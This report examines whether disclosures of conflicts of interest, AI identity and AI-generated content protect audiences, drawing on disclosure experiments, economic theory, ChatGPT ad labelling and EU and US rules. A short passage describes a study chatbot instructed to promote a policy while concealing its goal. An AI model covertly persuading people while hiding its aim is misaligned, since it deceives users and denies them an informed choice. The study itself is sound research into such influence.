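# Do Disclosures of AI Use and of Interests Protect Audiences?

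## What disclosure is and what protecting an audience would mean

Disclosure means telling people something about the source of information or advice that they could not easily see for themselves. Physicians disclose fees from drug companies, stock analysts disclose their firms' holdings, and many laws and company policies now require a similar notice when a text or image comes from AI or a chat partner is an AI. Legislators like disclosure because it costs little and leaves everyone free to choose. In *Disclosure*, a review of the economics and psychology, Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman (2014) counted it among the most common and least disputed tools of public policy. They favour disclosure but pointed out how little data there was to show that it works.

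OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) gives an example of a labeled ad. Someone asks ChatGPT for help with a potluck dinner and gets a list of planning tips, followed by a box with a small "Sponsored" label offering an enchilada kit from a grocery company. OpenAI began showing ads to adults on its Free and Go plans in the United States in February 2026, and by August it had extended them to Britain, Brazil, Japan and other countries. The company states that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, and its help page adds that they run on systems separate from the chat model. If that is right, the label applies only to the box and has no bearing on the tips.

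A company could also sell influence over the tips themselves, and then the same word would be a much more serious warning. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes something in between. Since September 2026, the company has been testing Sponsored Agents, which let a person who clicks an ad talk with an agent that the advertiser sponsors.

### Four kinds of notice

In this report, the adviser is whoever gives the information or recommendation, such as a doctor, a broker, an author or an AI model. The audience is the people who receive it and may act on it. A conflict of interest exists when the adviser, or whoever controls the adviser, gains from advice that is not best for the audience. The definition includes whoever controls the adviser because an AI model has no money of its own, but its developer can profit from its advice.

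The label on the enchilada kit is an interest disclosure, a notice that the adviser has a stake in what the audience does, such as a commission, a sponsor or an owner. The shopper learns that money changed hands, but not whether it changed the advice. Sah and Feiler (2020) stress in *Conflict of Interest Disclosure With High-Quality Advice* that a conflict is a risk of bias, not proof of it. For example, a financial adviser may recommend the fund that pays a bonus because it is the best fund.

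An AI-identity disclosure is a notice that the audience is talking to an AI system. ChatGPT users already know this. Someone on the phone with a fluent customer-service voice may not, but they still wouldn't learn from the notice who profits from the call.

An AI-use label is a notice that someone made a text, image, sound or video wholly or partly with AI. If the photograph of the enchiladas had one, the shopper would learn that the picture may not show a dish anyone cooked, but not whether the kit is any good or who paid for the listing.

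An intent disclosure is a notice of what the adviser is trying to get the audience to believe or do, and how. For a sponsored agent it might read, "This agent aims to sell you the kit and will stress how little time you have to cook." The label "Sponsored" alone would leave the audience to work out what the sponsor wants and how the agent will try to get it.

Extra detail in a disclosure may not help the audience. *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain's doctoral dissertation, describes an experiment with Don Moore in which 112 students estimated quantities such as the US population after seeing a suggested figure that was 50% too high or 50% too low. Some students read that the figure came from a person trying to push their answer up, or down. Others read only that the person may have been pushing in one direction or the other, and a further group read that the figure was random. The students'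 answers followed the suggested figure, and the wording of the warning made no significant difference. With 112 students and four wordings, the experiment could have detected only a fairly large difference.

### Three routes to protection

In *The Limits of Transparency*, Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011) summarise the usual theory of disclosure, which is that recipients discount the advice, relying on it less to allow for the adviser's bias. According to Cain, for this to succeed the audience must be able to estimate whether and how far the conflict of interest has affected the adviser, they must be able to correct for it, and the disclosure must do no harm of its own that they leave uncorrected.

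Estimating the size of the bias is the hard part. A shopper who reads "Sponsored" has to guess how much the sponsor's money influenced the recommendation, and most shoppers have nothing to base the guess on. Loewenstein and colleagues suspect that people in this position may ignore the notice. Advisers may also be unaware of their own bias, and Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, think this is usually the case in medicine. An audience watching for deliberate deception will underestimate unconscious bias.

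A notice can also protect people by changing how the adviser behaves. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) ran a game in which advisers knew how many dots on a large grid were filled, while the audience saw only a small patch and earned money for estimating the number accurately. In one version, advisers could choose between pay that rewarded an accurate estimate and pay that rewarded a heavily inflated one. Among advisers who could keep their choice private, 63% chose the pay that rewarded inflation, compared with 33% of those who would have to reveal it.

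Something similar happens outside the laboratory. Loewenstein, Sah and Cain, in *The Unintended Consequences of Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, give the example of car makers, who quickly changed their designs once rollover statistics became public. Loewenstein and his colleagues think disclosure, where it works, mostly works this way. Advisers can also change for the worse, for instance through moral licensing, the feeling that disclosing a conflict entitles them to act on it.

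Finally, disclosure could protect audiences through journalists, regulators and rivals who read the notices and act on them. The American Prospect's review of the book *Full Disclosure*, by Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil, described the hope that citizen groups and the press would use disclosed information to publicise failures and push for improvements. In the United States, a 2010 law requires public disclosure of industry payments to health professionals, down to gifts worth about $10. Yet *The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023) reports that when researchers asked people to find their own doctor on a website run by the news organisation ProPublica, only 8% managed it. Records that so few patients can find will do little to protect them by making them more sceptical, but the records could still protect patients if a reporter uses them or if a doctor turns down a dinner for fear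 of press coverage.

Outsiders already scrutinize AI advertising in this way. Four researchers used 91 simulated accounts to see which ChatGPT users get ads and found that lower-income users were more likely to see them, according to Communicate's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. Clear labels presumably make ads easier to count in studies like this.

### The standard: how much error is left

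Suppose the enchilada kit is worth 100 to the shopper, and a sponsored agent makes it sound worth 120, so the bias b is 20. The shopper is mildly suspicious and subtracts a discount d of 5, so they value the kit at 115, which is 15 too high. In general the remaining error is |b − d|, and a disclosure improves the audience's judgement only if it reduces that error.

Now suppose there is a notice. The shopper reads it, grows warier and takes off 12 instead of 5. But the agent's sponsor expects this and has the agent talk the kit up to 130. The shopper ends at 118, an error of 18, and is worse off even though the discount has more than doubled. As long as people discount by less than the full bias, a notice helps exactly when it raises the discount by more than it raises the bias. Here the discount rose by 7 and the bias by 10.

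| Invented case | Bias (b) | Discount (d) | Error left |
|---|---|---|---|
| No notice | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| Notice, advice unchanged | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| Notice, adviser exaggerates more | 30 | 12 | 18 |
| Notice, adviser becomes honest | 0 | 12 | 12 |

The bottom row shows the harm from overcorrection. The adviser's advice is now unbiased, but the audience still subtracts 12 and so undervalues a kit that would have suited them. If the adviser had been honest from the start and the audience had believed it, the notice would have raised the error from 0 to 12. Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman imagine a sick patient who learns of a doctor's conflict and stops seeing the doctor at all. In six experiments by Sah and Feiler, advisers gave good advice, but disclosing a conflict made people more inclined to change advisers, even when they had all the information they needed to see that the advice was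 good. The effect could reverse when the disclosure showed that the adviser had recommended against their own interest.

Averages can hide the error. If advice is biased by 20, and half the audience ignores the notice while the other half discounts the advice by 40, the average discount is exactly 20 but everyone is wrong by 20. Cain expected disclosure to scatter people's estimates in roughly this way, because people fall back on their own poor information and on differing guesses about how selfish advisers are. So the error has to be measured for each person and then averaged. Where the advice concerns a choice, such as which of two treatments to have, the error is whatever the person loses by picking the worse one.

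This standard covers only the effects of a notice. A patient may have a right to know about a doctor's fees even if knowing does not help the patient decide.

### What studies measure

Hardly any study observes b and d directly. Researchers measure some of the following instead:

- noticing: whether people register the notice when it is in front of them
- recall: whether they can report it afterwards
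- trust: how they rate the adviser or the advice
- belief: what they take to be true, such as a price or a population
- choice: what they buy, sign or vote for
- welfare: whether they end up better off, in money, health or accuracy

A change in one of these often does not carry through to the next. People can notice a label and then forget it within minutes, or decide that it does not matter. They can also trust an adviser less and still follow the advice more often. Sah describes an experiment on a ferry, where a man offered passengers either $5 or a lottery ticket worth less than that on average. When he made no recommendation, 8% chose the ticket. When he recommended it, 20% did. When he recommended it and disclosed that he would get a bonus if they took it, 42% did, although they trusted him less. Many said they did not want to imply that he was biased.

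In the dots game, disclosure lowered the audience's trust in the advice but made its estimates less accurate. Sah and Loewenstein tested a version in which advisers could not refuse the conflicted pay, and found that disclosing it lowered trust from 3.48 to 2.98 on a five-point scale. But the advice also got worse, overshooting the true number of dots by an average of 92 with disclosure and 29 without. The audience's estimates overshot by 100 with disclosure and 14 without. On average, then, the audience discounted the advice by about 15 dots when the conflict was hidden and did not discount it at all when the conflict was disclosed, despite reporting less trust in it. Their mean earnings fell from $1.37 to $0.65 with disclosure, though this drop could more easily be due to chance than the change in the estimates could.

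In March 2026 OpenAI reported that its advertising pilot had no impact on its consumer trust metrics and that few people dismissed the ads. Trust could have held steady because users noticed the labels and correctly judged the answers to be unaffected, or because they never noticed the labels. A label's wording and position could affect whether users notice it, and both have already changed. In June 2026 Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Ads Drops Sponsored Label For Ad Label* (2026) recorded that "Sponsored" had become "Ad" and had moved from the top left of the box to the right of the individual ad.

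### Reading the numbers

Researchers preregister a study by publicly filing their hypotheses, sample size and planned analysis before they collect data. This matters because they have many outcomes to choose from. If a notice affects none of six independent outcomes, and a researcher tests each at the usual 5% threshold, there is about a 26% chance that at least one will appear statistically significant. Sah and Feiler preregistered one of their six experiments.

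Percentage points measure the difference between two percentages. On the ferry, disclosure raised the share choosing the lottery from 20% to 42%, an increase of 22 percentage points, or 110% in relative terms.

Cohen's d, which is unrelated to the discount d above, is the difference between two groups' means divided by the standard deviation within the groups. It allows a change in a trust rating to be compared with a change in a count of dots. In the dots game, trust fell by 0.50 with a standard deviation of about 1.07, a Cohen's d of 0.47. Bias in the advice rose by about 63 dots with a standard deviation of about 96, a Cohen's d of 0.66. By a rough convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

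Researchers can use an equivalence test to evaluate a claim that a notice made no difference. A nonsignificant result is weak evidence for such a claim, because a small or noisy study is likely to miss real effects. In an equivalence test, researchers first set the largest difference they would call negligible, then check whether the data rule out anything larger.

In the version of the dots game where advisers could choose their pay, for example, estimates were too high by an average of 28 dots without disclosure and 19 with it, a difference far from statistically significant. But the guesses varied so much that the 90% confidence interval for that difference, calculated from the published means and spreads, runs from about 51 dots lower with disclosure to 34 dots higher. If we treat 10 dots, the margin within which the audience got paid, as negligible, the whole interval would have to lie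 between −10 and +10 to pass the test. It extends far beyond both limits, so these estimates cannot show that disclosure made no difference.

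## The case for disclosure: it informs, it deters and it is owed

Supporters of disclosure can accept that audiences did badly in the dots game and still want notices. Some think a market of sceptical buyers would do better than the people in the game. Others expect advisers to give up interests they would have to disclose. Still others think people should know who is paying, whether or not the information helps them. Evidence against one of these arguments may not weaken the others.

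### Information: why silence should be bad news

The best-known economic theory of disclosure implies that sellers with nothing to hide will disclose information even if no law requires it. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version in 1981. In Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, buyers expect that any product information a salesman withholds is unfavourable. Economists call the resulting disclosure "unravelling".

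*Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) turns the theory into a simple game. A computer draws a whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and shows it to a sender. The sender can report the number or stay silent, but cannot lie. A receiver then guesses the number. The receiver earns more for a closer guess, and the sender earns more for a higher guess, whatever the number is.

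Suppose every sender stays silent. The receiver's best guess is the average, 3, which pays the sender about 57 units of the experiment's currency. A sender with a 4 could report it and earn 90, and one with a 5 could earn 110, so both report. A silent sender must now have a 1, 2 or 3, so the receiver guesses 2. Senders with a 3 then gain by reporting, so they report as well. The receiver's guess for silence falls to 1.5, and senders with a 2 report. Only senders with a 1 gain nothing by reporting, so the receiver guesses 1 when a sender is silent.

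The same reasoning applies to conflicts of interest. A financial adviser who takes no commission would say so, one who takes a small commission would disclose it so that clients did not assume a large one, and so on down to the most conflicted adviser. If this worked, governments would need only to punish false statements. Dranove and Jin (2010) point out in *Quality Disclosure and Certification* that where the theory holds, a costly mandate is inefficient and unnecessary. The argument that a disclosure law is needed to inform people therefore has to rest on cases where unravelling fails.

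The basic result can fail in many ways. Dranove and Jin list eight assumptions behind it, including that the audience can trust the report. If nobody can check a broker's claim to be independent, a conflicted broker can make it too, and honest brokers gain nothing by making it. Similarly, ChatGPT users who read that ads do not influence its answers cannot inspect the system to check.

Disclosure must also be free. Suppose each sender earns the receiver's guess, and reporting costs 1.2. If all senders start out silent, a sender with a 5 reports and keeps 3.8, which is more than the 3 earned by staying silent. Silence is then worth 2.5, so a sender with a 4 reports and keeps 2.8. Silence is now worth 2, and a sender with a 3 would keep only 1.8 by reporting, so senders with a 1, 2 or 3 stay silent. A mandate would make them report too, but that may not be worth the cost. Dranove and Jin cite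 a result by the economist Boyan Jovanovic that when cost is the only reason for silence, compulsory disclosure is socially excessive.

Advisers must also know the facts about themselves. If some do not, those with bad news can stay silent and pass as uninformed. A mandate can make this worse, because a company that must publish whatever it finds may investigate less. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that limits its studies of side effects. An AI developer that had to publish any evidence that its model favours the company's own products would have a similar reason not to test for it.

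The theory's most important assumption for protecting audiences is that they are sceptical. In Jin and colleagues' experiment, people played 45 rounds of the game with changing partners and took both roles, so everyone knew what a sender could and could not do. Receivers got no feedback on whether they had guessed right. Senders withheld more than the theory predicts, and many receivers guessed far above the average of the numbers that senders were hiding. In the journal version, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) added that senders' beliefs about what receivers would do were accurate on average, and that senders who expected receivers to be more credulous withheld more.

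The 2015 version also tested some remedies. Telling receivers the true number after each round worked, but few real markets could copy it. Jin and colleagues point out that nobody would tell diners a restaurant's hygiene grade after the meal. Telling receivers the average number that senders had disclosed made no difference. Telling them what fraction of senders had reported each number improved their guesses and led senders to disclose more. Doing the same for commissions would require someone to know the commissions of brokers who didn't disclose them, which is an argument for a compulsory register.

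Evidence from outside the laboratory supports the same conclusion. For *Failure of Unravelling Theory?* (2021), researchers sent employers 12,301 job applications that varied in what they revealed about the applicant's degree class, a common British measure of academic quality. The results did not support the theory that buyers assume the worst when a seller discloses nothing. Dranove and Jin note that restaurants have usually kept their sanitation reports to themselves until regulators forced them to publish.

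So there is a good case for mandatory disclosure where facts are checkable, cheap to report and easy to hide from a trusting public. But the same people who fail to draw a conclusion when nothing is disclosed must then interpret the notice correctly. A calorie count is easy to interpret, whereas a disclosure of interests leaves them to estimate the bias.

A mandate to reveal interests may also reduce what the audience learns about the product. *Advisors with Hidden Motives* (Onuchic, 2022) models a seller who knows both an object's quality and how profitable its sale would be, and who chooses what to reveal about quality to steer buyers towards profitable objects. If the law makes profitability public, that steering stops working, and the seller may no longer have reason to reveal anything. The buyer then understands the seller's motives better but knows less about the object. This result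 is theoretical, not observed in a market, but it means that even a perfectly rational audience is not guaranteed to gain from an interest disclosure.

### Deterrence: interests that advisers would rather not admit

Disclosure can deter conflicts of interest even when the audience reasons poorly about them. In Sah and Loewenstein's dots game, about half as many advisers accepted pay that rewarded exaggeration when they would have to disclose it as when they would not. In such cases the audience gets better advice because the adviser has avoided the conflict.

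Disclosure can deter advisers from accepting an interest only if they are able to refuse it. A doctor can turn down a speaking fee, but a broker whose firm sets the commissions cannot turn them down without changing jobs. An AI model has even less control, because its developer chooses how to train it and how to make money from it, so any pressure from disclosure would have to fall on the developer.

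The pressure can come from people who are not customers. Dranove and Jin credit an American law of 2000, which required the disclosure of cars' rollover risks, with fostering the minimum performance standards introduced in 2005. Those standards would benefit even buyers who never looked at a rollover rating. Publicity can also lead to a ban. After the collapse of the energy company Enron drew attention to accounting firms that sold consulting services to the companies they audited, American regulators barred firms from doing both for the same client.

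Limited evidence suggests that exposure could hurt those who run persuasive chatbots. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), British adults talked to a chatbot that was promoting a policy on behalf of a campaign. Those who first read the chatbot's actual instructions, which included an order to conceal its goal, judged the campaign's methods less acceptable and favoured stronger penalties for it than those who read only that the content was AI-generated. The differences were about a third of a point on the rating scales. No real campaign faced any consequences, so the study is evidence that exposure gives campaigns a motive to behave better, but it doesn't show that they would.

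Disclosure deters the conduct that people must disclose, but advisers may respond by shifting their effort or money elsewhere. Dranove and Jin describe evidence that publishing hospital death rates encouraged hospitals and doctors to avoid the sickest patients. Similarly, a firm that had to disclose commissions could instead reward its brokers for the same sales through salary reviews.

An experiment in which audiences ignore a notice therefore does not refute the deterrence argument. Evidence that advisers keep accepting the same interests, or replace them with ones they do not have to report, would count against it.

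### Entitlement: owed whether or not it helps

One argument for disclosure is that people have a right to know who or what is addressing them and who is paying, and a notice serves its purpose by telling them. Someone who discovers that a friend was paid to befriend them has a complaint even if all of the friend's advice was good, because the friend took away their chance to decide, knowing the facts, whether to have the friendship. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that covert influence is objectionable because its purpose is concealed.

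The European Commission defends the EU's new rules by arguing both that disclosure informs people and that it is owed to them. Its *Safer and more transparent AI* (2026) says notices will let people make informed decisions and better protect themselves from misinformation or deception, a claim that experiments can test. Its *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* also tells companies to interpret an exception to the rules narrowly because it "deprives people of transparency". On this view, people lose something when they are not told, whatever they would have done with the information.

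Evidence that a notice left beliefs and choices unchanged does not count against the argument that people are entitled to disclosure. Such evidence often comes from experiments that rule out the choice this right is meant to protect, which is whether to engage. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, for example, required participants to exchange at least two rounds of messages with the chatbot, and they note that people approached by a real campaign could ignore it or leave.

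Other evidence does bear on the argument that disclosure is owed. If nearly everyone already knows a fact, a notice gives them nothing they were owed. If people cannot find or understand a notice, they have not been told. The many people who could not find their own doctor on ProPublica's website, for example, hardly received what they were owed. A notice that misleads people is worse, because it violates the right it was meant to fulfil.

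Surveys can help show whether people want disclosure. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses*, asked 48 people in April 2025 about advertising in chatbot answers. About 65% called it unacceptable and 4% acceptable. More than a third raised concerns about trust and objectivity, and one feared that hidden ads would influence people's choices without anyone noticing. The sample is too small to represent the public, but the worry these people describe is about not being told, so it would remain even if the hidden ads were for good products.

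Supporters of disclosure have a harder time dismissing proof that a notice does harm. If a patient leaves an excellent doctor over a small disclosed fee, supporters can reply that the decision was the patient's to make, but they can't deny that the patient lost something.

The argument's weakness is that it does not say which facts people are owed. An adviser could disclose fees, friendships, politics and the software behind every sentence, but few people would read it all. One workable test is whether the audience would feel deceived if they learned a fact later. By that test, people seem to be owed disclosure of an adviser's stake in the advice at least as much as disclosure that a machine wrote it, yet most of the new laws on AI concentrate on the machine's role.

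### What the rules require

The table groups the main rules by the kind of notice they require. "Provenance" covers AI-use labels and hidden marks that let software trace content to an AI system.

| Rule | Applies from | What it requires | Kind of notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Federal Trade Commission policy on advertising | Policy statement of 2015 | Advertisers must make ads recognisable where people would otherwise be misled | Interest |
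| US Open Payments register | Law of 2010; public data since 2014 | Drug and device makers report payments to doctors and teaching hospitals | Interest |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | 2 August 2026 | Chatbots and similar systems inform people that they are AI | Identity |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for older systems | Generators put machine-readable marks in their output | Provenance |
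| EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | 2 August 2026 | Professional users label deepfakes and some public-interest text | Provenance |
| EU Regulation 2024/900 on political advertising | 10 October 2025 | Political ads carry a label, the sponsor's name and the logic of any targeting that uses personal data | Interest, with some intent |
| China's labelling measures for AI-generated content | 1 September 2025 | Services add visible labels and hidden marks | Provenance |
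| California's bot disclosure law | 1 July 2019 | Bots used deceptively to sell goods or sway votes reveal that they are bots | Identity |
| California's companion chatbot law | 1 January 2026 | Companion chatbots identify themselves where a reasonable person would be misled | Identity |
| California's AI Transparency Act | 2 August 2026 | Large generators offer visible labels and embed hidden ones | Provenance |
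| New York's AI companion law | 5 November 2025 | Companions remind users that they are not human | Identity |
| New York's synthetic performer law | June 2026 | Advertisers disclose AI-generated performers | Provenance |
| OpenAI's policy on ads in ChatGPT | February 2026 | OpenAI labels ads and keeps them apart from answers | Interest |

The American rules on interests are the oldest. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, does not prescribe one label for all advertising, but its 2015 statement, quoted by Xu and colleagues, treats promotional messages as deceptive if consumers cannot identify them as advertising and are misled into thinking they are independent or impartial. The commission's endorsement guides apply the same idea to people. For example, an influencer who is paid to praise a product has to reveal the connection if followers would not expect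 it.

Under the 2010 law on industry payments to doctors, companies report the payments to a government register, Open Payments, but nobody has to tell patients about them during a consultation. The register therefore fits the deterrence argument better than the information argument.

The European Commission's *Article 50* page sets out the duties that EU law places on different people. Providers, the companies that develop AI systems, must make sure people know they are interacting with one, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. Providers must give this notice by the start of the first interaction. The duty covers genuine two-way exchanges, not programs that merely collect data or send automated responses. Providers must also mark synthetic text, images, sound and video in a form that software can detect, except for source code and the results of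 routine editing.

The Act also places duties on deployers, the organisations and professionals who use AI systems. A deployer who publishes a deepfake must say that it is artificial, in a way people can perceive without special tools, so the provider's hidden mark is not enough. An unobtrusive notice is enough for evidently artistic or satirical works. AI-generated text needs a label only if its purpose is to inform the public on a matter of public interest. Even then, it needs no label if a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility. A newspaper can therefore print an AI-drafted article without a label if an editor checks its substance. The Act does not apply to private individuals who share deepfakes for fun.

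Deployers must also tell people when a system is reading their emotions or sorting them by biometric traits. According to the Commission, this notice need not explain what the system is for. A shopper could be told that a camera was analysing their mood but not that its owner was using it to decide when to offer a discount.

Only one of these duties was deferred. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law signed on 8 July 2026, gave providers whose generators were already on the market before 2 August until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks, according to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. The same law put off the Act's requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, which may explain reports that the EU had delayed its AI rules in general. Breaches of Article 50 can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

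China's measures impose similar requirements with fewer exceptions. They require visible or audible labels as well as hidden ones in the file's metadata. Online platforms must check for the hidden labels and flag suspected AI content to users. California's AI Transparency Act applies to image, video and audio generators with more than a million monthly users and also requires a free detection tool. Legislators delayed its start from January to August 2026.

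The American laws on companion chatbots address people who may know at the outset that they are talking to software. The worry is mainly that they will lose sight of this. New York therefore requires a reminder at least every three hours of continued use, and California requires reminders at the same interval for users known to be minors.

None of these laws requires a chatbot to state what it is trying to persuade its user to do. The closest is the EU's regulation on political advertising, which does not govern chatbots. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr propose borrowing its approach by adding the chatbot's aim and instructions to the identity notice that the AI Act already requires. They acknowledge that such a notice depends on the honesty of the company that writes it, and want it to be binding and open to audit. A regulator can easily verify "This is an AI system" but would need access to the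 prompt to verify "this system will stress the benefits and avoid mentioning the price."

OpenAI's labels on ChatGPT ads are interest disclosures that depend on each ad having its own box. Other designs would leave nowhere to put the label. Xu and colleagues describe proposals in which advertisers bid to influence an answer word by word as the model writes it. They also cite research finding that people struggle to recognise ads that a model blends in subtly. Their own scheme inserts finished ads between the sentences of a completed answer, so the platform can screen each ad beforehand and mark where it begins and ends.

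## The case against relying on disclosure: it can make advice worse

Critics of disclosure point out that an adviser who knows about a required notice may give worse advice because of it, while legislators usually focus on its effect on readers. The critics' original evidence is an experiment that Cain, Loewenstein and Moore published in 2005, in which students estimated how much money was in jars of coins.

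The best-known economic model of advice from a biased expert, which Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published in 1982, assumes that the audience knows the expert's incentives from the start. It therefore doesn't cover what happens when an audience that didn't know finds out, and the coin experiment tried to test that.

### The coin jars

The 147 participants were Carnegie Mellon undergraduates, and each was either an adviser or a member of the audience throughout. The six jars held between $10.01 and $27.06. Advisers could hold each jar and examine it closely, and they knew that every jar contained between $10 and $30. They wrote down a suggested value, and the experimenter shuffled the suggestions and handed them out, so nobody knew whose advice they were getting. The audience did not know the range and saw each jar for about ten seconds, from about three feet away, while the experimenter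 carried it across the room.

Members of the audience earned $5 if their estimate was within 50 cents of the true value, 50 cents less for each further 50 cents of error, and nothing if they were off by more than $5. In the first condition, advisers earned the same as their audience, and the audience knew this. In the other two, advisers earned more the more the audience overestimated the value, from $1 for an overestimate of 50 cents to $5.50 for one of more than $5. Only one of these two conditions disclosed how advisers earned money, in a note in large, bold, underlined type beneath the advice. The experimenters paid everyone a flat $7.50 plus their earnings from one randomly chosen round.

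The jars were worth $18.16 on average. These are the averages per jar:

| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Conflict hidden | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Audience's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the audience's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Audience's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

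Advisers also wrote down a private estimate of each jar's value and could earn up to $2 for its accuracy, so their advice can be compared with what they believed. Advisers with no conflict of interest gave advice 82 cents above their private estimates, compared with $3.32 for those with a hidden conflict and $7.10 for those with a disclosed one. The audience earned about a fifth less with disclosure than without it, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

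Disclosure raised the average size of each person's error from $5.14 to $6.69, a clearly significant difference, even though it nearly eliminated the error measured by |b − d|, which uses averages. With disclosure, the advice was $6.00 too high on average and the audience discounted it by $6.02, leaving an error of two cents. Without disclosure, the advice was $2.00 too high and the audience discounted it by $3.35, leaving an error of $1.35.

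The averages look good because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Disclosure made advisers' suggestions higher and much more scattered, and audience members could not tell whether their adviser was restrained or shameless.

Nearly everyone undervalued the jars, including the advisers paid for accuracy, whose private estimates averaged $15.62. Inflated advice was therefore sometimes closer to the truth by accident, so Cain also measured errors against what the accurate advisers believed each jar was worth. By that measure, the bias rose from $4.54 to $8.54 with disclosure, while the discount rose only from $3.35 to $6.02. The average individual error rose from $4.52 to $6.20. The results for averages depend on the measure used, but disclosure increased individual errors on both.

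### Two reasons to exaggerate to an audience that knows

Strategic exaggeration means biasing advice further because one expects the audience to discount it. In the coin game, an adviser with an $18 jar earns the maximum once the audience's estimate passes $23. If the adviser expects the audience to subtract $3, they need to suggest just over $26. If they expect a disclosure to make the audience subtract $6, they need to suggest just over $29.

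Loewenstein and colleagues admit that the logic is shaky. A purely selfish adviser would give the most profitable advice with or without a notice, and overshooting in the coin game carried no direct penalty. Yet advisers with a hidden conflict went only $2 above the true value on average. They may have held back for fear that the audience would dismiss a wild number. If so, a notice might lead some advisers to raise their suggestions to make up for the audience's discounting, and others to lower them to seem believable.

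The other possible restraint is conscience, which moral licensing can weaken. Almost any creditable act may do this, not just disclosing a conflict. Cain cites experiments by Benoît Monin and Dale Miller in which people who had been able to show they weren't prejudiced were afterwards more likely to act on racist or sexist stereotypes. Disclosure also gives advisers an excuse, because they can reason that the audience has been warned and should look after itself. This excuse seems to explain the coin game results better than a sense of moral credit does, since the experimenters imposed the disclosure and advisers could hardly take credit for it.

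Strategic exaggeration and moral licensing predict different amounts of harm. Suppose an adviser wants the audience's estimate to end up $5 too high and correctly predicts how much the audience will discount the advice. With strategic exaggeration alone, the estimate would be $5 too high with or without disclosure, so disclosure would be useless but not harmful. Moral licensing could make things worse, because the adviser might now be comfortable with an estimate $10 too high. In the coin experiment, the audience's average estimate rose by $1.33 with disclosure, which is small enough to be chance, so the averages can't distinguish between these explanations.

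*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examined strategic exaggeration and moral licensing separately in its first two studies. In Study 1, on strategic exaggeration, many of the advisers who changed their advice in response to disclosure made it more biased, but a smaller group toned it down because they expected an audience that knew about the conflict to reject obviously inflated advice. In Study 2, on moral licensing, people thought it less unethical for an adviser to give biased advice intending to mislead if the adviser had disclosed the conflict first.

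Loewenstein and colleagues call the second result strong evidence for licensing. It shows that people hold the belief that licensing requires, but it concerns only moral judgement, and people don't always do what they think is permissible. The judgement is also not obviously mistaken, since someone who admits to gaining from a high estimate deceives the audience less than someone who hides it. Neither study shows how much of the extra $4 in the coin advice came from licensing and how much from strategy.

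Research on licensing in general has also become less consistent, with many online studies failing to replicate the effect. *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* (2025), a meta-analysis of earlier experiments, tested whether people license themselves more when others are watching, as they would if they cared mainly about their reputation. Its evidence that people use licensing to feel good about themselves in private was inconclusive. A doctor who discloses a fee has the patient watching, but the coin advisers wrote under code numbers, so it is less clear whose good opinion they could have been relying on.

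### House prices: when the audience loses

The audience in the coin game had very little information, so perhaps they could not have done well. Study 3 in the 2011 paper used a task where people knew more. According to Cain's dissertation, 261 people took part, and the audience estimated the sale prices of four real houses near the Carnegie Mellon campus. They had a photograph, a map, and details such as the floor area, the lot size and the number of bathrooms. Advisers also had the tax authority's valuation of each house and the recent sale prices of similar houses nearby.

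Each adviser kept the same audience member for all four houses, so advisers had some reputation to lose. Conflicted advisers earned more when their audience guessed higher, up to $5.50 if the guess was at least $50,000 too high. Where the experimenters required disclosure, advisers had to copy out a sentence about this incentive by hand, directly beneath the suggested price, so few people are likely to have missed it.

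This time the audience discounted the advice significantly more when they knew about the conflict, and discounting moved their estimates towards the truth. But the discount grew less than the bias did. The houses sold for about $190,400 on average. Without disclosure, advisers suggested about $236,100, a bias of $45,800, and the audience took off $14,900. With disclosure, the suggestions rose to about $255,400, a bias of $65,000, and the audience took off $25,800. So the discount grew by about $11,000 and the bias by about $19,000, and the error in the average estimate rose from $30,800 to $39,200.

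That last difference could easily be due to chance. The evidence that disclosure reduced audiences' earnings was stronger. Audiences earned $1.37 a house when advisers did not disclose a conflict of interest, and 87 cents when they did. When advisers were paid for accuracy, audiences earned $1.86 whether or not the advisers disclosed this.

In both experiments, the experimenters announced true values partway through. This did not noticeably help the audience, though it could have helped in only two or three rounds. Cain expects disclosure to work better for people who already know how much to discount advice, such as institutional investors and experienced lawyers. House buyers are in a worse position than even the students, because they rarely learn what the houses they turned down sold for.

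Robertson (2010), in *Biased Advice*, repeated the audience's half of the coin experiment online, using photographs of jars and the average advice from the original study. People's errors, measured against the accurate advisers' own valuations, averaged $3.56 with unbiased advice, $4.85 with biased advice and no notice, and $6.49 with a notice and the worse advice that disclosure had produced in the original study. This supports the claim that audiences don't compensate for the extra bias, but it doesn't test whether disclosure makes advisers exaggerate more, because Robertson fixed the advice in advance.

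Laboratory experiments disagree on that question, as Cain and Banker acknowledge. They argue that disclosure tends to work in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose, whereas bias in medicine is mostly unintentional. The objection is fair, but it also applies to the coin-jar experiment, where advisers who suggested $7.10 more than they privately believed were exaggerating on purpose. A doctor who sincerely overrates a sponsor's drug may not respond to a notice in the same way.

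### Too many notices, and too few rules

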